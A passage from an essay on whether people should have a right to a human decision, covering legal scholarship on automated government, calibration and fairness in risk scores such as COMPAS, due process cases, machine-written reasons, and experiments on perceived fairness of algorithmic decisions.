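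Huq objects that scattered individuals cannot use a right to a human decision to correct a faulty system, but it is hard to see how they could do so with the right he proposes. Taylor could tell that the agency had made a mistake about her, but not whether its system was well calibrated, because that depends on thousands of other people's results. Huq expects regulators to share the work with the courts, and in practice regulators would probably have to do most of it.

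### Government agencies

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar who studies regulation, applies a similar argument to the everyday work of government agencies. Before Huq, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued that machine learning could make this work more accurate and less biased. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe existing procedures as "human algorithms" and advise officials to ask, case by case, whether a digital one would do better.

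US law requires agencies to justify what they do. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that agencies could meet this requirement even when they use software that nobody can fully explain, and compares such software to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. An agency could likewise describe its system's purpose and general design, and show that it performed at least as well as the old procedure in tests.

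Comparing an automated system to a thermometer works best when the software measures something. Anyone who doubts a thermometer can check it against a second one, but there is no similar way to check whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. The law also sets temperature limits separately from the thermometer, whereas a system that issues refusals has a built-in threshold that the agency still has to defend.

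Coglianese also thinks automation could strengthen democratic control. An agency with thousands of officials cannot be sure they all follow its policy, but software does what its designers specify, and they have to specify its goal precisely. This would help most where the legislature has a precise goal. Where a statute is vague because legislators disagreed, somebody at the agency will have to settle the disagreement before the software can run.

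Coglianese concedes that an automated state might lack empathy, and wants people to keep some opportunity to speak to an official. But *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, in which Coglianese endorses Huq's argument, points out that human agencies can be perfunctory and can take years to decide. Coglianese expects people may one day demand a right to a machine decision instead.

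### How well people decide

Huq's argument depends on evidence that people decide worse than machines. Much of the evidence he had in 2020 came from criminal justice. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a kind of simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew. One study Huq cites found that they doubled, so that a defendant could get six more months by coming before a harsh judge.

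Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that using an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City could have reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more of them, or jailed up to 42% fewer with no increase in crime. These are estimates, partly because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Huq himself calls the example ambiguous, since the benefit depends on how police, prosecutors and judges would respond to a better forecast.

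Asylum decisions give more recent evidence of inconsistency. According to TRAC (2025), a US research group that compiles court records, one judge in the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over about six years, and another in 4.8%. TRAC explains that judges in the same court should have a similar mix of cases if the court assigns cases at random, but not if some judges have specialised lists. If these two judges had similar cases, at least one was very often wrong.

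A court can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on the asylum law blog The Asylumist, reports that US immigration judges granted only 4.9% of asylum cases in February 2026. If every judge denied every case, their decisions would be perfectly consistent, but they would wrongly reject every genuine refugee. The post attributes the rise in denials mainly to two changes affecting people who arrived at the Mexican border.

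None of this compares people with current AI, but Posner and Saran (2026) do so in *Silicon Formalism*. They gave GPT-5 an exercise that 61 US federal judges had done in 2017 and 2018. A passenger is badly hurt in a car crash, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas caps the relevant damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would let her recover the full $750,000. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both parties lived.

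The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also chose it every time. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, but they had the same documents as the models.

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, and a judge could reasonably decide that the place of the accident mattered more. The judges also applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Some of them may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. Anyone who agrees with them may think the models' perfect score is a fault. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same pair, in which the older model GPT-4o also followed precedent more closely than human judges did and was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant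 was.

The experiment tests whether a decision-maker applies the law as written, which is a different skill from predicting who will reoffend. But it suggests that Huq took too narrow a view of what machines can do. He left most legal disputes out of his argument, and models now handle at least some of them more reliably than judges working under time pressure.

### What calibration does and does not secure

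A well-calibrated score can still treat groups very differently. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In A, 50 have a 60% risk of default and 50 have a 20% risk. In B, 25 have a 60% risk and 75 have a 20% risk. The score is calibrated in both groups, but the lender refuses everyone with a 60% risk, which means 50 applicants from A and 25 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
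|---|---|---|
| Refused (score of 60%) | 50 | 25 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted (score of 20%) | 50 | 75 |
| Accepted and repay | 40 | 60 |
| Share of good payers refused | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Share of defaulters accepted | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A good payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B, although a score of 60% means the same thing in both groups. This is because more people default in A (40%) than in B (30%). If a lender refuses a fraction *r* of a group, the refused have an average risk *s*, and the whole group has a default rate *b*, then the lender refuses a share *r*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*) of the group's good payers. Here *s* is 0.6 for both groups, but *r* and *b* are both higher in A, and each increases the share of good payers refused.

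The lender could close the gap by refusing only 21 of the 50 high-risk applicants in A. It would then refuse about 8 of A's 60 good payers, or 14%, the same rate as in B. But it would be lending to 29 high-risk applicants in A while refusing everyone in B with the same risk, and a refused applicant from B could fairly ask why.

The dispute over COMPAS has the same structure. US courts use this commercial tool, which was also used in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high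 risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their figures right. ProPublica compared people who turned out to be harmless, as in the "good payers refused" row of the table, and Northpointe compared people with the same rating. Black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending, and computer scientists have since proved that when the rates differ, no score can satisfy both sides unless it predicts perfectly. Huq therefore treats the dispute as one about equity, which accuracy cannot settle. He adds that going back to human judges would not avoid the problem, because their mistakes can fall unevenly too. He suggests choosing whatever places the smallest total burden on the racial minority.

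Calibration also depends on what the records measure. Suppose 30% of people in each of two districts commit some offence, and the police catch all the offenders in one district but only half in the other. A score calibrated to arrests would give people in the first district a 30% risk and people in the second 15%, although both groups offend at the same rate. Checking the score against later arrests would not reveal the error if the police kept catching the same share of offenders in each district.

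Calibration also does not guarantee that a score distinguishes between individuals. If 40% of group A and 30% of group B default, a lender could give everyone in A a risk score of 40% and everyone in B a score of 30%, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated. If it refused anyone who scored above 35%, it would refuse every good payer in A and accept every defaulter in B. Huq's wider definition would presumably rule this out, but only through its requirement of equality, and someone would still have to choose between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's.

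### The reply that accuracy answers a different complaint

A defender of the right could say that Huq has shown how to make fewer mistakes, when Susienka's complaint was never about mistakes.

Huq would probably answer that "dignity" means little without a fuller theory, and that machines may protect it better than people do anyway. A claimant in a busy welfare office has to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may take a dislike to the claimant. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision is a habit our children will not share, and says it might be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

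The welfare office is a good counterexample to the view that human contact is always respectful, but it does not quite answer Susienka, who asks for recognition, not freedom from embarrassment. Calling her demand aesthetic also seems hasty. If a firm is right to dismiss an employee but does it by text message, the employee can object to the manner of the dismissal, and most people would take the objection seriously. But they would not think the firm should have used a less reliable method of choosing whom to dismiss. Huq could accept that the manner of a decision matters and still deny that it is worth many extra mistakes.

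His point about costs also applies to an optional right to a human decision. If defendants can choose after seeing their scores, those with bad scores will ask for a judge and those with good scores will keep the machine's decision. The judge then sees mostly high-risk defendants, and each one wrongly released is a danger to someone who had no say in the choice. Making defendants choose before they see their scores would prevent most of this gaming. But if judges are less accurate than the machine, their errors would still endanger other people, so the case for the option is stronger where the person choosing bears most of the risk.

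### Errors repeated at scale

Even those who put accuracy first have to accept that an average error rate can hide how the errors are distributed. Suppose a good payer applies to five lenders, and the loan officers at each wrongly refuse 20% of good payers. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five lenders refuse is about 1 in 3,000. If the lenders instead all rely on the same credit score, and it leads them to wrongly refuse only 10%, each lender makes half as many mistakes, but 1 good payer in 10 cannot get a loan from any of them. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but those mistakes are unlikely to coincide as completely as the mistakes of lenders using the same score.

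GPT-4.1, one of the older models that Posner and Saran tested, shows how this could happen in a court. It was right half the time, about as often as the judges, but it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the parties lived. A Wyoming litigant would at least have had a chance of drawing a human judge who applied the rule. Disagreement among the judges might also have alerted an appeal court, whereas a model that makes the same mistake every time produces no disagreement.

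When a system repeats the same mistake across many decisions, one repair can fix it everywhere, whereas nobody can retrain a thousand judges overnight. Huq's argument depends heavily on whether machines' flaws are easier to find and remedy than people's. They may well be easier to remedy, but finding them can be hard. A lender, for example, can't learn whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay unless it deliberately lends to a few of them. Huq also concedes that agencies can have financial reasons to leave bad records uncorrected.

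He recommends regular audits, and concedes that individual reviews might help reveal faults in a system even if they are a poor way to correct each case. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to keep people like the one who helped Taylor. A faulty system may have refused thousands of claimants before anyone notices, so the agency must repair it and also reopen the earlier cases, including those of people who never complained.

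## The argument for a hearing, reasons and a chance to contest

Suppose the refused loan applicant gets an email saying that their debts are too high for their income. They can do little with this because they don't know which debts the lender counted, whether it included a car loan they paid off last year, or whether removing that loan would bring their score below the threshold. If the lender gave them these details, listened to their answer and reversed the refusal when the answer was good, it would treat them as someone capable of arguing a case, which is the status Waldron thinks the law gives everyone. On this view, it matters less whether a person or a program made the original decision.

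In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) separate two reasons for letting people contest decisions. Contesting can correct errors, and it can also be valuable in itself, because inviting someone to answer respects their dignity whatever the result. These reasons can favour different procedures. For example, an online form for reporting wrong data might correct many errors without giving anyone a hearing. An official who could listen but not change anything would correct no errors, and the invitation to answer would mean little because no answer could succeed. A procedure that respects people in this way therefore also needs some power to correct mistakes.

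### Rules hidden in code

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that American law was badly prepared for automated government. An agency normally has to give people notice and a hearing when it decides their individual cases, and to publish its rules and invite comments when it makes rules for everyone. Benefits software decides individual cases and also makes rules, because programmers can accidentally change the existing rules when they translate them into code.

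Colorado launched an automated benefits system in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%.

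Citron imagines a 60-year-old Colorado woman who receives food stamps and loses her apartment. She stays with her sister for two weeks, then lives on the street. She is homeless under federal law, which can entitle her to more help, but the software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have entered the stay incorrectly, or a programmer may have excluded anyone who stays with relatives. The software also prompted caseworkers to say whether a homeless claimant was a "beggar", a question that appears in no federal or state policy. The woman cannot tell which of these lowered her food stamps, so she does not know what to dispute.

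A hearing might not help someone contest an automated decision, because the hearing officer may have automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Courts usually disqualify hearing officers only for a personal connection to the case, so an officer who trusts computers still counts as impartial.

Citron therefore wanted agencies to keep audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. She also proposed training hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the software. She wanted agencies to publish the code and test it on difficult invented cases before using it. These proposals suit software that follows written rules, since an audit trail can show which rule produced a refusal. They are harder to apply to a neural network, which has learned millions of numerical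 weights. A complete record of its calculations might contain nothing a claimant could recognise as a mistake.

### Due process and its price

The US Constitution gives this view legal force through due process, which applies when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. A benefit that someone already receives under a statute counts as property. How much procedure the person can demand depends on a test that Justice Powell (1976) set out for the Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

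George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed one point in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits anyway. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that due process entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

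The court told judges to consider three things:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguards would cost in money and administrative work.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and he would get back pay if he won later, although the court acknowledged that a final decision took more than a year. The decision to stop benefits also rested mainly on medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, the court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a claimant might have nothing to live on while waiting.

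The private interest of Citron's homeless woman is closer to the one in *Goldberg*. Back pay next year will not feed her this month.

A program that has more than doubled the error rate plainly carries a greater risk of error than the written reports in Eldridge's case. But the value of a hearing depends on where the mistake is. If the caseworker misrecorded a claimant's stay with her sister, the claimant can explain and the officer can correct the entry. If the code contains the wrong rule, the officer may run the case again and get the same answer. The claimant would then need an audit trail or an expert who can read the code.

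She is likely to lose on the government's costs. Suppose that an expert charges $40,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a faulty rule, and that the cut costs the woman $1,000 over a year. The expected benefit in her case alone is $250. But if the same rule costs 1,000 recipients $1,000 each, the expected benefit is $250,000. In general, the expected benefit exceeds the expert's fee when *pNL* is greater than *F*, where *p* is the chance of finding a fault, *N* the number of people it affects, *L* the loss to each and *F* the fee. Here the break-even point is 160 people.

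Citron criticizes the *Mathews* test because a court looking at one claimant will count the full cost of a software repair but hardly any of its benefit, since the same repair can be applied to other claimants at almost no extra cost. This matters little for ordinary hearings, because the government has to pay for each new one.

Powell's opinion gives Citron some support, since he wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases" should shape procedure. But nobody knows *p* or *N* at the start, and if the mistake turns out to be the caseworker's, the expert's work may help no one. This makes audit trails the most practical of her proposals, because they would often be a cheap way to find out whether a case needs an expert.

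### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

From 2011 to 2016, the Houston school district judged its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which compare pupils' progress in tests with the progress a statistical model predicts. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The SAS Institute, which supplied the scoring software, treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district. According to Education Week (2017), the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. One of them, Daniel Santos, was rated ineffective even though he had won awards for his teaching.

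The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Even a teacher who found a mistake could not easily get it corrected. The district had explained that correcting a score would mean paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's scores too.

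The judge rejected the claim that any use of the scores was irrational, so the teachers' success did not depend on whether the scores measured good teaching. He did not order SAS to reveal its methods, but if the company kept them secret, the district might have to stop firing teachers based on the scores. The parties settled later that year, so there was no final judgment, and other courts do not have to follow the opinion. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

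The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk tool in the ProPublica dispute, rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

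The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the criminal records and the questionnaire answers behind the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Any report containing the scores must include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned the tool's treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

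These conditions resemble Citron's proposals for hearing officers, but they help the judge more than the defendant. Loomis could have pointed out that a recorded arrest never happened, but he could not have argued that COMPAS gave too much weight to a real one, because he did not know how much it gave. This hardly matters if the score makes no difference to the sentence, but then it is unclear why the judge needs to see it.

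### Beyond the human in the loop

Due process does not bind a private lender. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a similar right that would also cover private decisions. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI rely mostly on checks of whole systems, such as audits, and they want individuals to be able to challenge their own results too. In a 2025 ruling that Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, the EU's Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest automated decisions.

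Kaminski and Urban classify schemes for contesting decisions by whether they use detailed rules or broad standards, and by whether they provide only a procedure or also a substantive right. The American law on credit card bills, one of their examples, has detailed rules and gives cardholders a substantive right. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The bank must then investigate by a deadline, may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, and must remove the charge if it was a mistake. A statute saying only that customers "may contest" a charge would let the bank decide how long to take and what to look at.

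Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), considers the usual justifications for that right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency instead. A "human in the loop" is someone who takes part in each decision. In an interview for the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl said that this "might be a good start" but often would not work. He would also involve people before, after and above the loop. For a delivery company that uses software to dismiss couriers, this could mean consulting the couriers before installing it, giving a dismissed courier reasons and a review, and making someone responsible for monitoring the system's effects.

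Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* about policymakers who respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person to the process. What that person can achieve depends on their job. Someone who is there to catch errors needs time and information, while someone who hears complaints needs the authority to act on them.

Adams-Prassl harshly criticizes a right that an employer can satisfy with a signature. This criticism does not refute Susienka, who never thought a signature was enough, and it does not apply to every part of the right. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes a right to contest a decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of automation, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions. Someone who thinks that dignity lies in being able to answer back needs only the right to contest, and may not need the reviewer to be human.

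### Reasons written by a language model

People cannot answer a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and officials can now have software write those reasons. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI system in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend a result and write an analysis to support it. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

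Five minutes is not enough to check much. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour-long hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee who conducted the hearing might remember enough to notice a mistake. Anyone else would have to trust the draft, including its account of which witness was telling the truth. Experts cited by Pasquale warn that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a mistake the referee misses may be permanent.

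Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a red-light camera ticket or an online fishing licence. For most other decisions, he thinks a human should work out the reasons. He rejects comparing AI to a law clerk who drafts a judge's opinion, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and has no experience of what losing a benefit is like.

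He also relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A minister had to consider written representations about land that some First Nations women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the representations himself. Otherwise, Justice Kiefel explained, he would be considering only "someone else's view of them".

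The argument about prediction is the weaker of the two, because how a model produces text does not show whether the text gets the case right. In Posner and Saran's car-crash exercise, the models followed the law more reliably than the judges did. The argument from *Tickner* would apply even to a perfect summary. But the statute in that case gave the duty to the minister personally, and Pasquale notes that American courts focus more on whether an agency explained its decision than on whether an official considered the case in person.

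To be useful to a claimant, a reason has to identify something they can answer, and the decision has to depend on it. Suppose a department refuses a woman's claim on the ground that she lost her job for missing shifts. She brings a timesheet showing that she worked them all, and the department replies that she was rude to customers. If it would have found another ground whatever she disproved, the missed shifts were never its reason. Officials have always been able to replace one ground with another, but a language model can produce a plausible new one in seconds.

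Metikoš and van Domselaar describe a similar problem with explaining opaque models. Several contradictory explanations may fit the same output, and someone given the wrong one may base their appeal on a factor that barely mattered. Simpler models are easier to explain faithfully, though they are sometimes less accurate.

An agency could deal with much of this by committing itself to the reasons it gives, so that its decision is overturned if those reasons are rejected. American courts already impose something similar when they refuse to uphold an agency's decision on grounds that the agency did not give at the time. With that commitment, someone could use machine-written reasons to contest a decision, provided they can get the facts checked. Pasquale would still object because he thinks the people who lose are also owed a person's engagement with their case, a view close to Susienka's.

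### Who gets to complain

A right to contest helps only the people who use it. A researcher told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that contesting the use of her own data while working at Princeton was a "financially, emotionally and physically exhausting process", and she wondered how a single mother or a teenager would manage. Citron cites figures from the 1990s for Los Angeles County, where more than 70% of official findings of paternity were made by default and more than 20% of those defaults named the wrong person. At least 14 of every 100 findings were therefore mistakes that nobody had contested in time, in some cases because the man had never received notice.

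Appeals can also reduce the number of errors while making their distribution more unequal. Suppose an agency wrongly cuts off 100 people, 50 of whom have an adviser. Among those with an adviser, 60% appeal, compared with 10% of those without one. Even if every appeal succeeds, the agency corrects 30 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. People without an adviser then make up 45 of the 65 still wrongly cut off, or 69%, up from 50% before the appeals.

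Defenders of the right mostly answer that the procedure should require less of the claimant. The credit card law does this by suspending the debt as soon as the customer writes a letter, and *Goldberg* does it by keeping welfare payments going until the hearing. *Challenging the Machine*, a report published through Stanford, argues that the Constitution already requires agencies to adapt the opportunity to be heard to the "capacities and circumstances" of the people concerned. Agencies could start by writing notices that a tired person can understand on a phone.

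Another answer is to let people act together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes versions of a group right to contest AI systems. In the example, this could help the 65 people who remain cut off, if the agency had to reopen every case that a successful appeal showed to be affected by the same problem. It would help less with a problem unique to one person, such as a misrecorded fortnight at a sister's house. Kaminski and Urban want individual appeals in addition to audits because they do not expect appeals to be enough on their own.

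### An appeal to a machine

If a hearing matters because it lets people learn the reasons for a decision, answer them and get the decision changed, a program could in principle hear the appeal. It could explain the refusal in the claimant's own language at any hour, read everything they sent and answer as many questions as they had. It would also need the power to reverse the decision. Someone who wants appeals mainly to correct errors would prefer whichever corrected more of them, the program or a person. The program would have to differ enough from the system that made the original decision, because a model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistake.

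Those who value the chance to contest a decision for its own sake, as a form of respect, have to decide what that respect consists of. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish respect for litigants as rational agents from respect for them as social beings in relationships with others. A program that can follow an argument and change its decision in response to a good one arguably shows the first kind of respect, or at least allows the institution using it to do so. The second kind is harder for a machine to provide, and anyone who insists on it is asking for a human decision, though only on appeal.

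Letting claimants choose does not fully solve this. Someone who needs money for rent may accept an automated decision tomorrow rather than wait ten months for a hearing, even if they distrust machines. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes letting people give up their hearings for automated adjudication, partly because the most vulnerable would be under the most pressure to do so.

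Keeping a person at the end of the process also has a practical purpose, even for people who would be happy to argue with a machine, because some complaints are about the rule rather than its application. A Colorado claimant might have answered the question about begging truthfully and still objected that no public office should ask it. A program could interpret that objection correctly and pass it on, but it has no authority to change the state's policy. The complaint has to reach someone who has that authority or can make an official who has it respond.

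## Whether people feel degraded by automated decisions

Someone who complains that a lender's software reduced them to a number might be angry about being refused the loan, think the software misjudged them, or feel insulted that nobody looked at their case. Only the insult is about dignity, but any of the three can lower a person's rating of how fair the decision was, which is what most experiments measure. Participants typically read a short story in which either a person or an algorithm makes a decision, then rate its fairness from 1 to 7.

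### Early experiments

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a small British city to talk through 15 invented cases in which a computer had done something unwelcome, such as refusing a loan or freezing a bank account. The title comes from a participant who said that one decision was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored the actual ability of the man concerned. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But some participants accepted the refusals, especially when they relied on the person's own record. One thought it fair to turn down a borrower who had already failed to repay a debt.

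None of the cases had a human decision-maker, so the interviews cannot show whether people would have minded less if a bank clerk had used the same statistics. The researchers also dropped some standard questions about respectful treatment because people found them hard to apply to a computer. In their follow-up surveys of 325 and 65 people, the style of explanation mattered mainly to those who saw several styles side by side.

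*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) compared how fair people thought decisions by managers and algorithms were. In 2016, 228 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each read one story about a decision made by a manager or an algorithm. Their fairness ratings hardly differed for assigning maintenance jobs (6.21 for the manager, 5.90 for the algorithm) or scheduling shifts (3.96 and 3.61). Readers rated the manager's decisions as much fairer for choosing applicants to interview (5.78 and 4.2) and evaluating call-centre staff (6.11 and 3.39). Each version had fewer than 30 readers on average, so the study could have missed a modest gap in the first two tasks.

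Some participants called evaluation by a machine demeaning or disrespectful, and one said an applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine". Many others expected the algorithm to do the job badly, for example by looking for keywords or misreading a joke. Lee had told them nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. In a pilot survey, 21 people had said that algorithms would be slightly better at assigning and scheduling work, and managers better at hiring and evaluation. The fairness gap therefore appeared in the tasks where people thought the machine was less competent, which suggests that distrust of its accuracy explains a good part of the gap.

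### Being reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), asked 199 people about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the fairness of the process 4.92 if managers chose the workers and 4.21 if an algorithm did, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations. They also rated layoffs as less fair than promotions, by 0.44 standard deviations. The algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between layoffs and promotions, so people were not just blaming the software for bad news.

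In a larger experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a new way of making personnel decisions. Either an algorithm or a human resources team would decide, based on either figures such as hours worked or qualities such as leadership skills. Using an algorithm lowered the fairness rating by 0.11 standard deviations, while relying on figures such as hours worked lowered it by 0.18. What the employer measured seems to have mattered at least as much as whether an algorithm decided, so these employees might also have objected to a human resources team that relied on such figures.

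Newman and colleagues also asked 197 students to imagine an annual review in which a manager or an algorithm examined the same sales figures, customer surveys and video. On a scale that included the statement "this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number", the algorithm scored 4.80 and the manager 4.03, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations. The gap in ratings of fairness was smaller, at 0.39 standard deviations.

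This is weaker evidence that people feel degraded than it looks, because the other two statements on the scale were about whether the process would recognise the student's qualitative attributes and whether it would lose information about their performance. A student worried only about accuracy could have given the algorithm a bad score on both. Newman and colleagues themselves interpret the results largely in terms of accuracy. They think people consider algorithms less fair because people assume that algorithms work from incomplete information.

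### Human and robot judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tried to remove doubts about competence by telling participants that the decision-maker, whether a person or an algorithm, was very good at the job. In the first experiment, 1,710 American participants each read about a man who was seeking a refund for a camera, asking for bail on a drugs charge, or awaiting sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points lower when the decision-maker was an algorithm. In a second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

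Some participants read that John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Some also read that anyone could follow the decision on a flowchart and see how much each factor counted. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. Together these gains equal the gap between human judges and algorithms, so an algorithm that offered both did about as well as a human judge who offered neither. But both features raised human judges' ratings about as much, so a judge who offered both would still have been rated fairer than an algorithm that did the same.

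Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia then estimated how much of the gap participants' beliefs explained. They attributed 29% to beliefs about accuracy and 27% to beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts, but only 12% to beliefs about whether it had understood John's perspective and 2% to beliefs about whether he felt he had a chance to put his case. They concluded that people mostly care about the quality of the decision, and that better machines could therefore eventually close the gap.

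That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The estimates depend on an assumption that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. Participants also rated fairness before accuracy, so someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge might have given it a lower accuracy rating for that reason. The 2% is less surprising than it looks, because the story told participants whether John had a hearing. Failing to consider all the facts about John could be a failure of accuracy, or it could be a failure to pay attention to him, which is closer to Susienka's complaint. The researchers did not ask participants whether John would feel disrespected.

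### Separating outcome, accuracy and insult

The table compares the gaps in these experiments. The standard deviations for Lee and for the robot-court experiments are calculated from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Gap in points (1–7 scale) | Gap in standard deviations | What participants read about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, hiring | 1.58 | 1.2 | Nothing |
| Lee, staff evaluation | 2.72 | 2.4 | Nothing |
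| Newman and colleagues, promotions and layoffs | 0.71 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| Newman and colleagues, university employees | 0.17 | 0.11 | Nothing |
| Newman and colleagues, annual review | 0.48 | 0.39 | Both have the same data |
| Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, three stories | 0.47 | 0.24 | Both are highly competent |
| Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, bail | 0.58 | 0.33 | Both are very accurate |

Lee's gaps are by far the largest, and Lee chose two tasks that people thought machines did badly. In the table, only the robot-court experiments describe both decision-makers as accurate, but participants did not fully believe this, and they still thought the human judge was right more often. A better experiment would give both decision-makers the same record, such as 5 mistakes in every 100 cases, and check that participants accepted it. If the estimates for the bail story are sound, removing the difference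 in perceived accuracy would shrink the gap from 0.59 to about 0.42 points, so something other than accuracy also matters.

Because John gets the same result in every version, the outcome can't create a false difference between judges and algorithms, but it can still influence the ratings. With a human decision-maker, people rated the procedure 3.6 on average when John lost his camera refund and 5.0 when he received the maximum sentence for a robbery in which someone died. This 1.4-point difference is about three times as large as the one between humans and algorithms. Perhaps people thought he deserved the sentence but not the loss of his money.

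Insult is the hardest of the three to isolate. Most participants were guessing how someone else would feel, and none had lost a job or gone to prison. Newman and colleagues came closer to a real decision by telling 213 students that either a recruiter or an algorithm would score their video interviews, and again found that the algorithm seemed less fair. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) replaced stories with a game in which a person or a program could punish participants.

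### Whether the preference is fading

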